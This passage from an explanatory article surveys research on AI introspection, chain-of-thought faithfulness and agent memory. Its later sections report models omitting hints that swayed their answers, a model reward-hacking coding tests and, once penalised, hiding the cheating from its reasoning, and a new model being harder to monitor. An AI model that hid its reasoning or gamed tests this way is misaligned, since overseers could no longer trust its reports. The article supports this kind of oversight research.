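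The lens can show "black" as the start of "blackmail", but it has no single direction for the whole word. It also doesn't show how concepts fit together. For example, a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't reveal what the model represents as having eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues have built extensions for longer words and phrases, but these are less direct and have their own problems.

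### Attempts to repeat the work

Anthropic published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) on the findings. In another of the commentaries, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, concludes that the J-space picks out something significant, whether or not it is analogous to a global workspace. It also warns that people can easily read too much into results they interpret afterwards. Its author's views on whether models are conscious barely changed.

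Others have rebuilt the method. *JLence* attempts to reproduce the lens and its experiments on four smaller models from the Qwen and Gemma families, using an ordinary Apple computer. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* lets visitors explore the spider question with a Qwen model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article that also repeats a small example, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

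*J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt on a much older and smaller model. This could mean that the method is less reliable than it seemed, or that small models have nothing like a J-space. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space depends on a model's size, so a failure on GPT-2 doesn't contradict their results on Claude. It would be more worrying if the exchanges failed on a large model that could answer the same two-step questions.

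The reflection training is harder to check, because outsiders don't have Haiku 4.5's internal numbers or Anthropic's training tasks. They could still try the same procedure on a public model and add the missing controls.

### Agents with a built-in self-model

Other researchers have built the parts they wanted to study instead of searching for them in a finished model. In 2021, for example, Andrew Wilterson and Michael Graziano tested attention schema theory with an artificial agent that learned by trial and error to catch a ball. The agent saw clearly only inside a small movable window, which served as its attention. One version also received a map of where the window was, as a simple model of that attention. This version learned to follow and catch the ball, but did much worse when the researchers switched off the map.

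That drop alone shows little, because a network usually performs worse when it loses an input it has learned to use. A more informative result is that agents trained without the map from the start learned poorly, even though they had enough information to do the task in principle. But the researchers supplied the map, and it was accurate. They could test the effect of an inaccurate self-model by moving the map two squares to the left and checking whether the agent kept missing the ball on one side.

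Later studies have looked at cooperation. In 2023 Dianbo Liu and colleagues compared several ways of giving an attention schema to agents that had to work together. In their preliminary results, the best design used the schema as a recurrent internal control. In 2024 Kathryn Farrell, Kirsten Ziman and Graziano found that networks with an attention schema were better at judging what other networks were attending to, and that their own attention was easier for other networks to judge. The benefit was limited to such social tasks, and simply making a network more complex did not produce it.

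In December 2025 Yin Jun Phua published *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, which describes artificial agents with components based on rival theories of consciousness. Disabling an agent's self-model did not impair its performance on the task, but its confidence no longer matched its accuracy. Phua compares this to blindsight. Removing the workspace made the measures of access collapse, while shrinking it lowered them gradually.

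The collapse is unsurprising, since Phua designed the agents to use a workspace, and it is little evidence of whether brains are built that way. Less obviously, broadcasting amplified noise inside the agents and made them fragile. If the same happens with mistaken contents, a workspace could spread an error to many processes at once. A second family of agents withstood the noise even with its self-model switched off, so the self-model can't have been the only thing protecting it.

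## What AI models say about their own reasoning

Phua's artificial agents could do a task well while misjudging how well they were doing it. Language models can similarly misdescribe their own reasoning, and people and other programs act on those descriptions. Researchers call a description faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the answer.

Most recent models generate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the answer as well as describe how the model reached it. If someone asks afterwards why the model gave that answer, it can base its explanation on the conversation so far and on what it learned in training about how people explain things. Someone can also ask about the model's internal state, such as whether it has a particular word in mind. The model can answer that accurately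 only by luck or by using its own activations as evidence.

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought affects its answer by cutting the chain short or adding mistakes to it. The answer changed much more often on some tasks than on others. When the answer doesn't change, the model probably reached it some other way, and the chain of thought is more like an explanation given afterwards.

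### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness is to ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Nisbett and Wilson used much the same logic with the shoppers who denied that a stocking's position had affected their choice.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tried to bias models by giving them worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A), or by telling them which answer the user favoured. This lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias. These models had not been trained to reason at length before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to do so mention such cues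 considerably more often.

Reasoning models often fail to mention hints that changed their answers. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. He asked them 498 multiple-choice questions and gave hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. According to an AI judge, they acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 per cent, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

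DeepSeek-R1 admitted to using a hint 75 per cent of the time in Young's test, almost twice as often as in Chen's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge applied a broader standard. Any such figure therefore depends heavily on the test.

A model's stated reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where models gave the same answer to contradictory questions. If a model answers yes both to "Is X larger than Y?" and to "Is Y larger than X?", at least one of its arguments must be unsound. If it also uses a different line of reasoning each time, its answer may have come before the reasoning. Reasoning models did better on this test, but not perfectly.

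### Which influences go unmentioned

These omissions make a chain of thought a skewed sample only if models omit some kinds of influence more often than others. Young's results let us compare kinds of hint, using two ways of deciding whether a model had acknowledged the hint.

| What the hint said | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, by AI judge | Acknowledged, by keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
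| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| A data tag lists this answer | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge social pressure, by the AI judge's standard. The hints in the top two rows caused 26 per cent of the changed answers, but only about 19 per cent of those in which the model acknowledged the hint.

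Some answers would have changed without a hint, and a model has nothing to acknowledge in those cases. This matters most for the hint about the model's earlier answer, which changed the fewest answers. Each kind of hint appeared in 5,976 runs, so if 2 per cent of the answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway, the hint didn't cause about 120 of the changes in each row. Removing them raises the figure in the top row from 36 to 44 per cent and the figure in the bottom row from 79 to 82 per cent, so chance explains only part of the gap.

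The scoring method matters more. The keyword method counted any reference to a professor as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to three AI judges. By this measure, models acknowledged the professor hint more often than any other. They apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for their answer. Similarly, a person might mention that a colleague disagrees with her, change her mind, and give some other reason for the change.

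Findings on illicit hints also conflict. Chen and colleagues found that models were less likely to mention hints that seemed to come from an unethical source, whereas Young found that models acknowledged such hints more often than any other kind. Young's version of the hint explicitly told the model to use the information, which may have made it harder to leave out. There is therefore good evidence that omissions vary with the kind of hint, but no general rule about which kinds models omit.

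DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints far more often when they conflicted with its own working. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave the model 445 easy logic puzzles, each with a note saying that the correct answer was (A). The model mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 cases where it was wrong, but in only 2 of the 146 where it was right. Someone who knew of the notes only from the model's reasoning would conclude that over 99 per cent of them were wrong, when the true figure was 67 per cent.

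Even a hint that agreed with the model's answer seemed to make a difference, which weakens the argument that such a hint doesn't need mentioning. Without a hint, the model rechecked its work on about 62 per cent of the puzzles whose answer was (A). With the correct hint, it rechecked 45 per cent of them. Cornish and Rogers identified rechecking partly from phrases such as "double-check", so they acknowledge that the hint may have changed only what the model wrote. Even so, the hint changed the chain of thought, which almost never mentioned it.

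More influences disappear between the chain of thought and the answer that the user reads. *Lie to Me* and a related paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), both measured this by searching for keywords. In the second, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not in 55 per cent of the 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint. The reverse happened in only 0.5 per cent. Young describes leaving the hint out of the answer as suppression. That may be too strong, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. To show that models suppress hints in particular, researchers would need to compare how often answers leave out hints and other equally important steps.

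### Schoolbook addition

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a model's explanation with some of the computation that produced its answer. It describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit. If the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the second finds that it ends in 5, the answer must be 95.

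When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. If so, its explanations will tend to describe methods that people write about. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain themselves.

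In other examples, the accuracy of Claude's chain of thought varied. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its chain of thought matched the steps that researchers found inside the model. When it needed the cosine of a large number, its chain of thought described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When it had a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. A missing trace is weaker evidence than a visible one, because the researchers' tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes.

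*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests models' explanations of their answers by inserting a sentence into their chain of thought, for example a reason to leave Einstein out of the answer, and then asking them to account for what they wrote. It reports that the inserted text affects the answers but that the models tend not to disclose it. Like the people in the choice blindness experiments, the models have to explain a result that someone else helped to produce.

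### Asking a model about its internal states

A model could describe itself accurately without examining itself. For example, it may say it is a neural network because its training taught it to. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first published in 2025) therefore requires that the report depend on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. A second requirement is that the model not work out its state by reading what it has already written.

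To test this, he added concepts to the activations of Claude models. For "dust", he recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation, where he had explained that he might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said yes, identified the concept, and reported the injection before using the word.

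When thoughts were injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported them about 20 per cent of the time. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. The same injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain its reports.

This model's reports of an injection are therefore much more informative than its reports of none. Suppose half the trials contain an injection. The model will miss about 80 per cent of the injections and correctly report none in all the trials without one, so when it reports none, there is still a 44 per cent chance that an injection is present. In one such failure, the injected concept was "ocean", and Opus 4.1 answered that there was no injected thought but then wrote that the ocean was calm.

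Opus 4.1 was better at identifying abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal", than other kinds of concept. It often added details that Lindsey couldn't verify, such as how intense a thought felt. When he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, it said yes in 42 per cent of trials with an injection and 20 per cent of trials without one. But it showed any sign of recognising the concept in only 2 of 50 responses.

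Other researchers have since found similar effects in models with public weights. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injections affected the models' internal scores for answering yes, although the models usually answered no. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.1 to 5 per cent, for example, someone who reads only one answer will almost certainly miss the change. The signal also weakened in the final layers, so these models may contain some information about their states that doesn't appear in their reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of extra training let models detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections and name 71.2 per cent of concepts they had not been trained on, without false alarms. The training may have brought out an existing ability or taught a new one.

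It is less clear what the models are detecting. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald propose that an injection may just make the text seem unusual to the model. *Latent Introspection* cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. A model could then detect that something was wrong without locating the problem in its own processing.

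Another test is whether a model can report more about itself than others can learn by observing it. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict either their own behaviour or another model's. Each model predicted itself better than the other model could predict it, although both had learned from examples of the same behaviour. This held in both directions, so the advantage wasn't just due to one model being more capable. In 2025, however, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Mahowald found no such advantage when they asked models about grammar. A model's answers about a sentence matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

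*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) makes the same comparison for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model can write a strange sentence and correctly infer that its temperature is high, much as someone might realize she is nervous by noticing that her hands are shaking. But another model can read the sentence and infer the same thing, and the paper concludes that models don't meaningfully introspect by this standard.

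These results are compatible if models have useful access to a few of their states and none to many others. Lindsey's tests are the best evidence for some access, because he changed the state himself and so knew what the model should have reported. But the tests put models in a situation that would never normally arise, so the 20 per cent success rate may be a poor guide to how well models report their ordinary states.

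### Rewarding the text

Training can change what a model reports without anyone intending it. Chen and colleagues trained a model on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hints, but in most versions of the test it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the training did not encourage the model to mention the hints.

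Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make the problem worse. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. The model often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat, so another model could catch it by reading the text. When the researchers also penalised the model for such thoughts, it cheated less at first. With further training it still cheated often, but it no longer mentioned this in its chain of thought.

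Suppose a model cheats on 40 tasks in 100 before the penalty and mentions it in its chain of thought in 36. After the penalty, it cheats on 30 and mentions it in 2. Someone who relied on the chain of thought would think cheating had fallen by 94 per cent, when it had fallen by 25 per cent. The chain of thought would also be more skewed, because the penalty selectively removed mentions of cheating.

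Anthropic's reflection training also changed what a model would say, but the model's behaviour improved. One difference is that Baker's team penalised their model for mentioning cheating while still rewarding it for passing the tests, even when it cheated.

For this reason OpenAI tries to keep automated graders, the models that help decide rewards during training, from seeing chains of thought. But OpenAI found that graders had seen them in some of the training of recent models. It argued that this had not damaged its ability to monitor those models, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees.

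Monitorability is how much a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. It is less demanding than faithfulness, because the chain of thought can omit most of the computation and still reveal that a model is cheating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model's system card, a longer safety document, calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

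OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary text. It also says Astra behaves better than Sol, receiving about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. A model that misbehaves less will have less misbehaviour to reveal in its reasoning. But if the system that raised the flags relied partly on chains of thought, a less revealing chain of thought could also have reduced the number of flags. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to identify misbehaviour from actions alone, then check how often the reasoning revealed it.

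The cause of the decline is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through some layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. In principle, this lets a model do more of its reasoning without putting it into words. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further. OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable results.

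### Notes an agent writes to itself

Many language models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. To use experience from one task in later ones, they need an external record, which is often a summary or lesson the model wrote itself. It is uncertain whether conscious contents in people feed back into the rest of the mind, but an agent's notes do feed back by design when it rereads them. Unless its designers add a complete log, the agent also has no equivalent of an unconscious process that keeps counting what the notes leave out.

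An early example was Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote a short account of what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. It solved 91 per cent of one set of programming problems, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4 without this method, but did slightly worse than GPT-4 on another set. The agent used tests it had written itself to decide whether a program worked. When a wrong program passed, the agent counted it as a success and so couldn't write a useful reflection on what had gone wrong. On the second set, 16.3 per cent of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4 per cent on the first.

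*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) measured how stored errors affect later tasks. One of its agents plans a path for a car, stores the result, and retrieves similar cases when it plans again. The researchers compared this agent with versions that stored the correct path instead of their own. The agents that learned from their own imperfect plans did worse almost immediately, under every tested storage rule. This is good evidence of feedback, because the researchers changed the content of the memory and measured performance on other tasks.

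An error can also persist after the note containing it is deleted, because the agent may learn it again from behaviour that the note produced. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, where a stored mistake affects what an agent does, from reproduction, where the resulting behaviour leads the agent to write the mistake into a new lesson. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how false claims can survive alongside true ones when an agent repeatedly rewrites one memory. If each rewrite had a 5 per cent chance of removing a false claim, the claim would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten rewrites.

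Luck can have a similar effect, because a bad decision sometimes turns out well and the agent may then record it as a good one. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) isolates this effect by scripting a decision of known quality and assigning its outcome at random. A model writes a lesson from the outcome, and other copies of the model then make a decision with the same evidence. Only their notes differ, so any difference between their decisions must come from the notes. Few experiments on people can separate a lesson from the evidence behind it so completely. The paper also cites work by Ye and colleagues in which the results of two self-improving methods varied widely between runs and depended on task order.

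The studies above mostly concern false notes, but a set of notes can mislead an agent even if each one is true. Suppose an agent tries to fix software bugs with either a quick patch or a full rewrite, and saves a note only when a fix works.

| | Attempts | Successes | True success rate | Success rate in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60 out of 60 |
| Full rewrite | 20 | 16 | 80% | 16 out of 16 |

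If the agent uses whichever method has more recorded successes, it will choose the patch. After another 100 jobs, the notes will contain about 120 successful patches and still only 16 successful rewrites. The evidence for patching will then seem even stronger, although patching succeeds about 20 fewer times per 100 jobs than rewriting.

The notes would also distort its view of its own ability. Suppose it should ask a person for help whenever its chance of success is below 70 per cent. By that rule it should ask before every patch, but because its notes contain no failures, it expects every patch to work and never asks. If asked how reliable it was, it could sincerely cite dozens of successes.

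Inverse-probability weighting can't correct this, because failures have no chance of entering the notes. But if the agent counted its attempts with each method, it could work out that patches succeed 60 per cent of the time and rewrites 80 per cent, without a detailed record of each failure.

Recording only failures can cause the opposite problem, the hot stove effect. One agent in five would fail at its first rewrite. If that agent then wrote itself a note to avoid rewrites, it would give up the better method after a single attempt.
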